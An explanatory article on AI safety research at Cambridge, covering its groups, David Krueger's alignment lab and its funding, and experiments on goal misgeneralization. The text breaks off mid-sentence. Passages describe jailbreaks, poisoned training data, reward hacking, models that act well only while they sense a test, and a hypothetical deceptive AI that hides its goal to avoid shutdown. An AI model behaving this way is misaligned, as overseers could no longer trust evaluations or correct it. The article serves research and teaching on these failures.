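# Technical AI alignment and machine learning safety research in Cambridge's engineering and computer science departments

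## The Cambridge groups and the three kinds of safety research they do

Several research groups at the University of Cambridge work on the safety of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. Some researchers try to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, some study when people can rely on these systems, and others study how attackers break them. Most work in the Department of Engineering or the Department of Computer Science and Technology, formerly the Computer Laboratory. One group, which David Krueger led in Engineering from 2021 to 2024, made alignment its main subject. The others mostly came to safety from older interests in statistics and computer security. Two interdisciplinary centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), study the wider risks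 and social effects of AI.

### Two departments

In Engineering, the safety work sits mainly in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), part of the Information Engineering division. The University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory* describes two sides to the lab. One studies the brain through mathematical models and experiments with robotic and virtual reality interfaces. The other is the Machine Learning Group, whose members work on nearly everything in the field. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *About Us* singles out Bayesian methods as a strength. A Bayesian method represents what a system doesn't know as probabilities and revises them as data come in, so each answer comes with a measure of its uncertainty. That measure matters a good deal for safety, though few people took up the methods for that reason. Zoubin Ghahramani, one of the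 group's leading figures, joined the department in 2005, according to the University of Cambridge. Carl Rasmussen, a professor in the group, heads CBL.

Computer Science and Technology is a large department made up of small groups. The University of Cambridge counts around 340 people in research there, including PhD students. The Artificial Intelligence Group, one of the two groups that matter most here, covers a wide range of subjects, from Mateja Jamnik's work on automated reasoning and explainable models to Pietro Liò's work on medicine. Neil Lawrence, who joined the department from Amazon, is the first holder of a chair supported by a gift from the AI company DeepMind, according to the university's announcement, *Cambridge appoints first DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*.

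Members of the Security Group study cybercrime, tamper-resistant hardware and processor designs that limit the damage a software flaw can do. The University of Cambridge also lists the dependability of whole systems, including their economics, among the group's interests. The University of Cambridge's *Security Group* doesn't list machine learning as a subject for any of the academic staff, but the group does work on attacking and defending learned models. That work grew up around Ross Anderson, who died in 2024, and Robert Mullins, a professor of computer architecture in the same department. Mullins gives efficient and secure machine learning as a current research focus in *Robert Mullins*.

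People move easily between the departments. Ferenc Huszár was a member of the Machine Learning Group in Engineering and later joined the Computer Science staff. He then led a research programme on robust AI with Ghahramani, who was in Engineering, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* notice.

### Who works in a group, and why one departure can end it

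A Cambridge research group is usually one academic and the people they have recruited. Professors, associate professors and assistant professors hold university posts that combine research with teaching. Research staff are in a weaker position. According to the University of Cambridge's *Staff Type*, external grants normally pay for them, and they work closely with a principal investigator, the academic in charge of the project. In October 2025 the university changed the title of its most senior research staff from Director of Research to Research Professor, except for those who asked to keep the old title. Adrian Weller, who leads much of the work on trustworthy machine learning in CBL, therefore appears under both titles.

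The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Machine Learning* (2025), published in July, advertised a permanent post in Engineering at £46,735 to £59,139 a year for someone who would lead a research programme. By contrast, the university's *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (Fixed Term)* (2026), published in April, advertised a post in the same department at £33,002 to £46,049 for someone who would work on a project about antibiotic discovery. Research associates are typically postdocs, people who have recently finished a PhD.

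PhD students in Computer Science spend three years researching a single topic under a supervisor. The department's MPhil, a master's degree, takes nine months and combines five taught modules with a research project that counts as much as seven. Engineering runs its own MPhil in machine learning and machine intelligence.

An academic's grants belong to the university. If the academic leaves, most grants can move to another British university, but only with the funder's written approval and the agreement of both institutions. The process is never quick, according to Dementia Researcher, a British careers site for scientists. Moving money abroad is harder. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, has a scheme for transfers to Austria, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, according to its *Transferring your research grant to another country*. A professor who leaves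 for Canada, as Krueger did, can't use it. Postdocs who stay behind keep their jobs only until the project's money runs out.

PhD students have more protection. The University of Cambridge's *Code of Practice for research students starting their course in 2025-26* requires the Degree Committee, a faculty body, to arrange other supervision if a supervisor becomes unavailable. The students' union, Cambridge SU, adds in its *SAS guide to managing supervisor issues 2025* (2025) that a departing supervisor can often continue supervising from elsewhere. Joint supervision also reduces the disruption when a supervisor leaves. Bruno Mlodozeniec began a PhD in January 2023 with both Krueger and Richard Turner, another member of the Machine Learning Group, according to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab's *Bruno Mlodozeniec*. David Khachaturov, in Computer Science, had both Mullins and Anderson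 as supervisors, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *David Khachaturov*.

The group therefore ends once its students finish, because nobody is there to recruit new ones or apply for the next grant. The department doesn't have to hire a successor in the same subject either. The 2025 machine learning post covered machine learning, decision making and deep learning, with priority for people well placed to work with Toyota, which had partly funded it. But for a second post that July, joint with LCFI, the University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) listed AI safety as one of several areas a candidate could choose. That post went to Miri Zilka, who studies high-stakes decisions in criminal justice and social care.

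### What machine learning systems are

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Large networks have billions of them. Numbers go in, such as a patient's pulse and temperature, and after many rounds of multiplying and adding, a prediction comes out. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training finds them: a computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, works out which way to move each weight to shrink the error, moves them all slightly, and does this again an enormous number of times. If *f* is the network, *x*ᵢ the input of example *i* and *y*ᵢ the right answer, training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

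(1/*n*) × [ loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ) ]

The loss is a number that grows with the error. Two features of the expression cause most of the problems described below. The loss measures what the designers wrote down, which may differ from what they care about, and the expression averages the loss over the examples they happened to have.

Often there is no list of right answers to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions, and a reward function scores the results. Training increases the total score the agent can expect over a run and produces a policy, the rule by which the trained agent chooses its actions. The reward function shapes the policy during training, but the policy can then run for years without a reward function, keeping whatever behaviour it learned. A lot of confused argument about AI starts with mixing up the two.

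A language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, specific set of data. Companies use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

### One hospital, three ways to fail

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Trustworthy machine learning aims to make models explainable, fair, robust, private and reliable enough for people to depend on. When it fails, people typically can't tell when to depend on a model. Machine learning security studies how adversaries deliberately make systems fail.

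A hypothetical hospital makes the differences easier to see. The example is plausible, since one student project in the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence Group* was on machine learning in emergency care. A nurse enters each patient's symptoms and readings, and a model ranks the patients for the only doctor on duty. Engineers trained the model by reinforcement learning in a simulated emergency department, with a reward function that scores shorter average waits higher.

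Four patients arrive together. One has early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and needs an hour with the doctor. The other three have sprains that take ten minutes each to treat. If the doctor treats the sepsis first, the four patients wait 0, 60, 70 and 80 minutes, an average of 52.5. If the doctor treats the sprains first, they wait 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes, an average of 15, so the policy that earns the most reward for short average waits treats the sickest patient last.

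That is an alignment failure rather than an ordinary malfunction, because the model performs its task very well but the engineers gave it the wrong task. More data or a bigger network would only make it better at finding the harmful order. The obvious fix is a reward function that counts harm to patients as well as minutes, and in this case it would probably put the sepsis patient first.

But a correct reward function doesn't guarantee a correct policy. Suppose nearly all the most serious cases in the simulation came by ambulance. A policy that puts ambulance arrivals first would score almost as well as one that looks for signs of danger. At a rural hospital where families drive their sick relatives in, the same policy would still sort patients smoothly, but by the wrong criterion. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues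 an unintended goal.

Even if the model has the right goal, staff may trust it too much or too little. Suppose it gives the correct priority to 96% of patients over the age of one but only 60% of infants, because the training records contained few infants. If infants make up 2% of arrivals, overall accuracy is about 95%. A nurse who knows only that figure will trust the model's ranking of a feverish baby, though it has a four in ten chance of being wrong. Without a warning that the model is less reliable for infants, a nurse who has had a bad experience with a baby may also ignore its good advice about adults. Umang Bhatt, an assistant professor at the university, works on this kind of problem, studying when and how people can trust AI systems and use them in their decisions (King's College, Cambridge, *Umang Bhatt*).

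In the third kind of failure, someone deliberately makes the model go wrong. A patient might discover that a phrase on the check-in form reliably moves people up the queue, and post it online. Or an intruder might alter old records just before the hospital retrains the model. *Adversarial machine learning*, by researchers at Imperial College London, describes the same two kinds of attack. Attackers can exploit a model's blind spots once it is in use, or inject malicious data when it is retraining. Ordinary testing does little to detect the first kind, because if one arrival in 10,000 uses the phrase, measured accuracy can fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. Security researchers therefore measure the worst case instead of the average. For an input *x* and a set of changes *d* that the attacker is able to make, they ask how large loss(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*) can get, and assume that the attacker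 will find the worst *d*.

One kind of safety research can sometimes catch a failure that another kind studies. Security research would have helped the sepsis patient least, because a model fully protected against tampering would still leave that patient until last. Tools from trustworthy machine learning would have had a better chance of helping, if the model's explanation listed short treatment time as a reason for a high place in the queue and someone read it and objected. A confidence score wouldn't have helped, because it could be high, and correctly so, for an order that gives the shortest average wait. Giving the model the correct goal wouldn't prevent the attack that uses the phrase on the form, because the attacker changes what the model reads without changing its goal. A security tester looking for the worst possible inputs might happen to find the failure with the infants, even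 though it involves no attacker.

Researchers work across these boundaries, and the names of groups are not a reliable guide to them. The University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* lists robustness, privacy, safety, explainability and fairness among his interests, which covers much of what a security researcher would claim. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts trustworthy, secure and reliable systems under one heading and divides the work into three stages: defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. The sepsis case belongs to the first stage, since the model would have passed verification against a bad specification. The ambulance case is harder to place, because the specification was fine but the training went wrong. Sorting by kind of failure has the advantage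 of keeping both cases under alignment.

| Group | Leading people | Dates | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Group (CBL, Engineering) | Zoubin Ghahramani, Carl Rasmussen, Richard Turner, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato | Ghahramani joined in 2005; continuing | Bayesian and probabilistic machine learning |
| Krueger's group (CBL, Engineering) | David Krueger | 2021–2024 | Alignment |
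| Trustworthy and responsible machine learning (CBL, Engineering, with ties to LCFI) | Adrian Weller, Miri Zilka | Continuing; Zilka's present post began in February 2026 | Explainability, fairness, robustness, high-stakes decisions |
| Artificial Intelligence Group (Computer Science) | Neil Lawrence, Mateja Jamnik, Pietro Liò, Ferenc Huszár | Continuing | Machine learning, automated reasoning, medical applications |
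| Security Group, with Mullins from computer architecture (Computer Science) | Ross Anderson, Robert Mullins, Alastair Beresford | Active by 1996; Anderson died in 2024 | Computer security, cybercrime, attacks on machine learning |

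## The alignment group David Krueger led from 2021 to 2024

David Krueger came to Cambridge in 2021 as an assistant professor, after a PhD at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. His group in CBL later took the name Krueger AI Safety Lab. On his University of Cambridge page, he wrote that he wanted to reduce the risk of AI systems getting out of control and causing human extinction, and that he was also interested in work outside machine learning, such as AI governance.

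Krueger wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that technical research might help but probably wouldn't be decisive. He explained why in an interview with Trazzi (2023), *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*. He thought researchers could keep getting better at alignment but wouldn't reach the standard needed when a failure could kill everyone. People would therefore sometimes have to agree not to build or deploy a system, which would take support from many academics who weren't yet worried.

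He also thought that most of the risk came from companies trading safety against performance when they develop and deploy their systems, and that more research wouldn't remove those trade-offs. *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) gives the example of keeping a person involved in an AI system's decisions, which gets very expensive. Everyone benefits when the risk of extinction falls, so no single company has enough reason to pay for reducing it.

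### Hiring people first and choosing projects later

By January 2023 Krueger had seven PhD students but no research agenda, a term he found grandiose. He told Trazzi that he had looked for talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the problem and would be good to work with, and had then put them together to see what happened. The students led their own projects. A group that works this way can try several approaches at once, which makes sense if nobody knows which will work, but one student's results are less likely to build on another's.

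In Krueger's group, Lauro Langosco worked on alignment, including goal misgeneralization. Usman Anwar worked on the safety of language models, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov on what they learn during fine-tuning. Stephen Chung studied reinforcement learning agents that plan ahead, and Shoaib Siddiqui studied how training data affect what a network learns. Bruno Mlodozeniec, whom Krueger supervised with Richard Turner, connected the group to CBL's probabilistic research.

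Other people joined the group for shorter periods or were more loosely affiliated with it. Thomas Bush took Cambridge's MPhil in machine learning and machine intelligence, then became a research assistant in the lab and worked with Anwar and Chung, according to Bush's own page. Karim Abdel Sadek, a master's student in Amsterdam, was an intern there and worked on reducing goal misgeneralization, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Fazl Barez, an interpretability researcher at Oxford, as an affiliate. Members also wrote with Cambridge researchers outside the group. CSER lists a paper with 22 authors, including Krueger, Langosco and Krasheninnikov, and also Adrian Weller and Umang Bhatt, who work on trustworthy machine learning.

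### Two GPUs per student

CBL had few GPUs, the chips researchers use to train neural networks. Adam Gleave, a manager of the charitable Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, looked into the shortage before the fund gave Krueger $200,000. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), Gleave estimated that the lab had around two GPUs per student, scattered across many small servers and workstations. A CBL student told him that the shortage limited which experiments people could run and wasted their time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger*, a later summary by the same team of grantmakers, dates the award to 15 February 2021 and puts the supply slightly lower, at fewer than two GPUs per group member, none of them state of the art.

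The later summary describes the money as start-up funds for computing, but Krueger could also spend it on PhD students. International students have few sources of funding in Britain, and he had received his job offer after many of that year's deadlines. He needed to make offers before other universities took the applicants. Gleave saw some risk that Krueger might use the unconditional funding for a student the fund wouldn't have chosen, but thought Krueger had a strong incentive to choose well.

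Gleave's larger argument was that too few academics could supervise safety research. At the time, only the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had a critical mass of academics working on technical safety, so students interested in safety often ended up in labs that did something else. Gleave estimated that training in a safety lab would save each student six months to a year of catching up after graduation, or three and a half to seven years of research time for seven students. The estimate leaves out people who would never have worked on safety without the lab. Gleave thought attracting them might be the largest benefit, though also one of the least certain. Many people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and a university lab could recruit from a much larger pool. The lab would matter less if supervisors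 became plentiful, but Gleave thought the grant would just about be worth making for its short-term effects alone.

Larger grants followed within months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, for general support of Krueger's group, but warns that some of the listed grants might not go through. Under a cost-sharing agreement between the two funds, the first $120,000 of any such money would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. In April 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $250,000 over four years. If Tallinn's grant went through in full, the group had at least $1.3 million from these three sources.

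Krueger was also among the recipients of a $16.6 million funding round in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), which doesn't list individual amounts. A £5,000 grant from Open Philanthropy paid for Anwar to do research with Krueger.

### "Foundational Challenges"

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), the group's most ambitious paper, is a research agenda for the whole field. It sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. Krueger (2024) wrote when announcing the paper that Anwar had conceived and led the project as a second-year PhD student and had done much of the research, writing and editing. More than 35 people from AI safety, machine learning and natural language processing contributed. They posted the paper in April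 2024 and revised it that September.

The agenda's typical intended reader was a first-year PhD student new to the subject. Krueger worried that junior researchers were crowding into a few topics, such as interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing internally, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. Nobody knew which topics would prove useful, so he wanted researchers to spread out. Most of the agenda concerns ordinary language model safety rather than extinction, though he saw a large and growing overlap between the two.

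| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding of language models | In-context learning; estimating capabilities; effects of scale; reasoning; risks from agents; interactions among several agents; trade-offs between safety and performance |
| Development and deployment methods | Misalignment from pretraining; limits of fine-tuning; unreliable evaluations; interpretability; jailbreaks and prompt injection; poisoned data and hidden triggers |
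| Sociotechnical challenges | Choosing which values to build in; misuse; untrustworthy systems; economic disruption; weak governance |

*Foundational Challenges* begins with in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given a few words of an invented language with their translations, a model may work out how to translate the next one. The paper describes this ability as central to the success of language models and its workings as a black box. This complicates safety testing, because even if a developer tests a model thoroughly and releases it with the same weights, users can still teach it something new through a prompt. To predict which behaviours a prompt can bring out, researchers would need to understand how the model learns from prompts.

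In the paper, Krueger raised two doubts about interpretability. He argued first that existing work often has no solid way to check the labels researchers give to parts of a network, and that checking thousands of them may not be feasible. For example, a researcher might label a part a deception detector because it becomes active when the text is about deception, when it really responds to courtroom language, which often appears in the same passages. His second, more basic doubt was that the network may not use human concepts at all. He pointed to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a network give a completely different answer. If the way a network represents a cat is that unlike a person's concept of one, even a perfect tool might find nothing a person could understand.

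The second doubt seems weaker than the first. A warped concept can still be useful to a monitor if it usually appears before bad behaviour, and a researcher can test whether it does without fully understanding the network. But others now share his scepticism. Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its work on reverse-engineering networks in late 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in that work misguided.

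Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, remain a problem. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that his colleagues had broken a model's safeguards every time they tested them.

Evaluation has become harder in one respect since the paper came out. A familiar worry then was that a model might have seen the test questions during training, so that a high score measured memory. Irving said that newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested, and that this tendency is growing fairly quickly. Writing new questions addresses only the first problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

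### Why do alignment research at a university?

Krueger had considered whether to work at a university or a company before he arrived in Cambridge. In Krueger (2021), *AI x-risk reduction*, he explained why he chose a university. His personal reasons were that he didn't like coding much, had more ideas than he could pursue alone and didn't want a boss. He also thought any technical research he could imagine doing himself would make only a marginal difference, and he expected to have more effect through other people.

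His main argument was therefore that an academic could train more new researchers than someone in industry. He guessed about ten in five years, compared with about three. If all of them went on to train others at the same rate, the academic's second generation would number 100 and the industry researcher's nine. But most people with a PhD never run a lab, so the real difference after the first generation would be much smaller.

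The writer of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, disagreed in the comments, arguing that students could get supervision from an ordinary PhD programme and that good research would do more for the field's growth by giving newcomers problems to work on. Working on "Foundational Challenges" taught a student to lead a large project, and the paper gave other students a list of more than 200 questions.

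The same critic found Krueger's argument about advocacy the most persuasive. A professor at a leading university has high status and good job security, and many academics regard employees of large technology companies as compromised. Krueger thought that reducing the risk would probably take radical changes in governance, and that companies were unlikely to support changes that threatened their business.

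Credibility mattered because many academics had dismissed the subject. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that they had felt the kind of suspicion people have of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion." Krueger's remedy was to write for academics, and in March 2023 he published a note, "Publish or Perish", that urged safety researchers to make their work legible to existing academic communities. When he asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they usually said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy. The first two answers rather support his case, since researchers who talk only to each other can easily miss their own mistakes.

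Universities also leave people freer to publish. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, according to Transformer. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people took on.

The case against is mostly about resources. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing. The three 2021 grants to Krueger's group would have covered less than a hundredth of that. Most academics also can't examine the internals of the best models, because companies don't release the weights. One commenter on *AI x-risk reduction* asked what a professor should do in a field where nearly all the important results came from industry. Such a professor's own research might matter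 little, and their only real contribution would be graduates who left for companies.

A reply, apparently by Krueger, suggested working with industry or lobbying for large public funding. It also defended toy problems, which are small artificial tasks that isolate one kind of failure, and said that scaling laws could help. Scaling laws describe how performance changes as models grow, so researchers can use small models to predict some results for large ones. Toy problems suited much of the group's work. For example, the group could demonstrate goal misgeneralization in simple video games without a frontier model. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible and help explain it, but they don't measure how often it occurs in a commercial assistant.

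Krueger later told Transformer that access to the best models varies within companies, and that some employees report having little more than academics do. Many researchers, he said, still believe they have to join a company to work on those models.

In 2021 Krueger accepted that working at a university makes less sense for someone who expects very powerful AI soon. He thought it was the clear choice if such AI was five to ten years away, and he was pessimistic about the chances of success on any shorter schedule. He led his Cambridge group for three years before leaving for the University of Montreal and Mila, where MATS's *David Krueger* now lists him. A PhD takes at least that long, so when he left, even students who had started in 2021 were only just reaching the stage when the benefits he saw in training new researchers could begin to appear.

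## Goal misgeneralization

The hospital model that put ambulance arrivals first was a case of goal misgeneralization. Its designers had rewarded the right goal, but in a new place the model kept its skills and pursued the wrong one. Lauro Langosco, of Krueger's group, helped produce the first demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network.

The project began outside Cambridge at AI Safety Camp, a research programme that brought the team together. Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported the first experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), before Krueger was involved. Krueger then proposed a formal definition and helped rewrite the paper, which came out in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with Langosco as first author.

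### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Suppose an agent is trained with a reward function *R*, and its environment then changes. Koch and colleagues count it as a failure of this kind if the agent now earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different function, *R*′, which they call its behavioural objective. An agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that goal helps an observer predict what it will do, even if the network contains no explicit record of the goal.

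Goal misgeneralization differs from a capability failure, in which an agent simply stops working. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues classed it as a capability failure when an agent's skills failed to carry over after they changed the contrast of the images it received.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the true objective falls. A reward-hacking agent does well by the reward function it trained on, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal does badly by it because the function was right but the agent is pursuing something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once if designers write an imperfect reward and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

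An AI system can have the wrong goal without being deceptive. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical deceptive system that has an unintended goal but behaves well, because it knows people might otherwise shut it down, until it can pursue that goal without being stopped. Goal misgeneralization could produce such a system, but the video-game agents described below do not conceal their goals.

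The 2022 paper also gives a mathematical test. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes: that an agent pursuing some goal produced it, or that a "device" did, meaning a fixed table of reactions to whatever lies in front. If both explanations start out equally likely, then

*p*(agent | path) = *p*(path | agent) / [*p*(path | agent) + *p*(path | device)]

On a 20 × 20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent. It gave 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. Koch and colleagues scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained networks, so the test covers only clear-cut cases. They concede that it is hard to choose a sensible range of possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

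### Coins, cheese and keys

The experiments used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agents received only pixels as input and usually trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which varied too much for agents to succeed by memorising a few routes.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. For the test, Koch and colleagues put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

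The agent still picked up many coins on the way, so the raw score is misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Shah and colleagues ran a more direct test by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so it had mostly been running into coins by accident.

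Koch and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even 2% cut how often agents reached the end of a test level without collecting the coin to roughly a third, and higher percentages cut it further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them everywhere.

In the maze experiment, the agent was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the team moved the cheese to random places, the agent still went to the corner. In a variant, the agent was trained to reach a randomly placed yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it almost always went to the yellow star.

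The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest gave a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key gave no reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in a corner of the screen.

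### What the agent had learned to seek

The training algorithm produces a policy, called the actor, and a critic, which estimates how much more reward the agent will get from its current state. The algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use them when it chooses a move.

Koch and colleagues averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 CoinRun images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to assign high value to the end wall, where the coin had always been during training.

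To test whether the actor had also learned to seek the wall, the team made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight on every time, although the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

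### Why the reward can't decide

Suppose an agent is trained on 1,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right and a reward of 10 for touching it. A policy that seeks the coin and a policy that runs to the right-hand end both touch the coin every time, so both average 10. Training adjusts the network only in response to differences in reward, and these two policies earn the same reward. More levels of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them. Rewriting the reward function more carefully wouldn't help either, because it is already correct.

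If the coin is moved in 20 of the levels and the policy that runs right still hits it by chance in half of those, that policy misses ten coins and averages a reward of 9.9. A policy that seeks the coin now earns more, but only by 1%, and training may stop before such a small difference changes what the policy learns.

The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which policy the network learns. That also depends on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of the network and its training method. Koch and colleagues suggested that the agent in CoinRun learned to keep moving right because this is such a simple rule for action. They also expected networks to favour goals that are easier to detect or that they can achieve more often, such as collecting keys rather than opening chests.

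These leanings can be arbitrary. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified maze to find out why they chose colour over shape. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, and the network receives red, green and blue as separate images. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line in the red image later preferred a yellow gem to a green line, while those that had used the green image tended to prefer the green line. Agents with identical training set-ups could differ in this way just because they had different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the levels it sees. One agent in a batch of 512 had a strong preference that none of the others shared. So a developer who tests one trained model can't assume a retrained copy will generalize the same way.

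### Is "goal" more than a description of behaviour?

The original definition of goal misgeneralization explicitly does not require a model to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to pursue it, and neither does Shah and colleagues' definition. Theirs requires that the model could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, and that its behaviour fits some other task instead.

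*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a stricter test of whether an agent in CoinRun acts in order to get the coin. If an agent is running to the end of the level to get the coin, it no longer has a reason to go there when the coin is placed directly in front of it. The standard agent still runs to the end, while an agent trained with coins in varied places changes course. This is more informative than watching the agent in ordinary play, though it is still evidence from behaviour.

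Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of Langosco's maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese placed anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the upper right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the upper-right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it did not ignore cheese altogether. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go to nearby cheese.

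In a layer partway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a grid of activations, tracked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

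So researchers can find and edit something that corresponds to a "goal" in this network, but there are several goals, and the surroundings affect which one it pursues. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the CoinRun agent, by contrast, doesn't represent the coin internally at all.

That result lends some support to *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, an essay that objects to the term. An agent can hardly misgeneralize an idea of the coin if it never had one. The essay also argues that people use the term for two separate problems. An AI system might have a single concept that departs from the intended one only in extreme cases, or it might have a mix of drives that happened to produce the intended behavior during training. The maze network looks more like the second case. The distinction matters for remedies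 because correcting one concept would not fix a mix of drives.

### Is it ordinary distribution shift?

Machine learning researchers have long known that models fail when conditions change, and that networks take shortcuts. A classifier that has seen cows only in Alpine pastures may not recognize a cow on a beach. Koch and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is a failure of this kind, but they name it separately because of the harm it can do. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can steer towards very bad outcomes, and gets more dangerous as its skills improve.

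Shah and colleagues found goal misgeneralization in an agent that had not been built to demonstrate it. DeepMind researchers had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe its score falling.

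*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a reward estimate. Improving the world model normally helps the agent cope with new conditions, but if the reward estimate is biased, a better world model only helps the agent plan more competently for the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues point out in *more examples of goal misgeneralization* that the failure can also occur without a clean break between training and use. One of their agents earned rewards for chopping trees and kept learning throughout. While it was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilful, it felled nearly all the trees, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

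The category becomes too broad if it includes every example its proponents have offered. Shah and colleagues include an image classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and they describe its goal as "detect snow". By that standard, almost any misleading correlation in a dataset would count as a goal. The term "goal misgeneralization" is most useful for systems that act over many steps, where competence affects the outcome.

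### Training against the worst level

If a few unusual levels can correct the goal, training could go looking for them. That is the idea of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Krueger and Usman Anwar, who was still at Cambridge, were among the authors. Their method relies on regret, the gap between what a policy π earns on a level θ and what the best possible policy would earn there:

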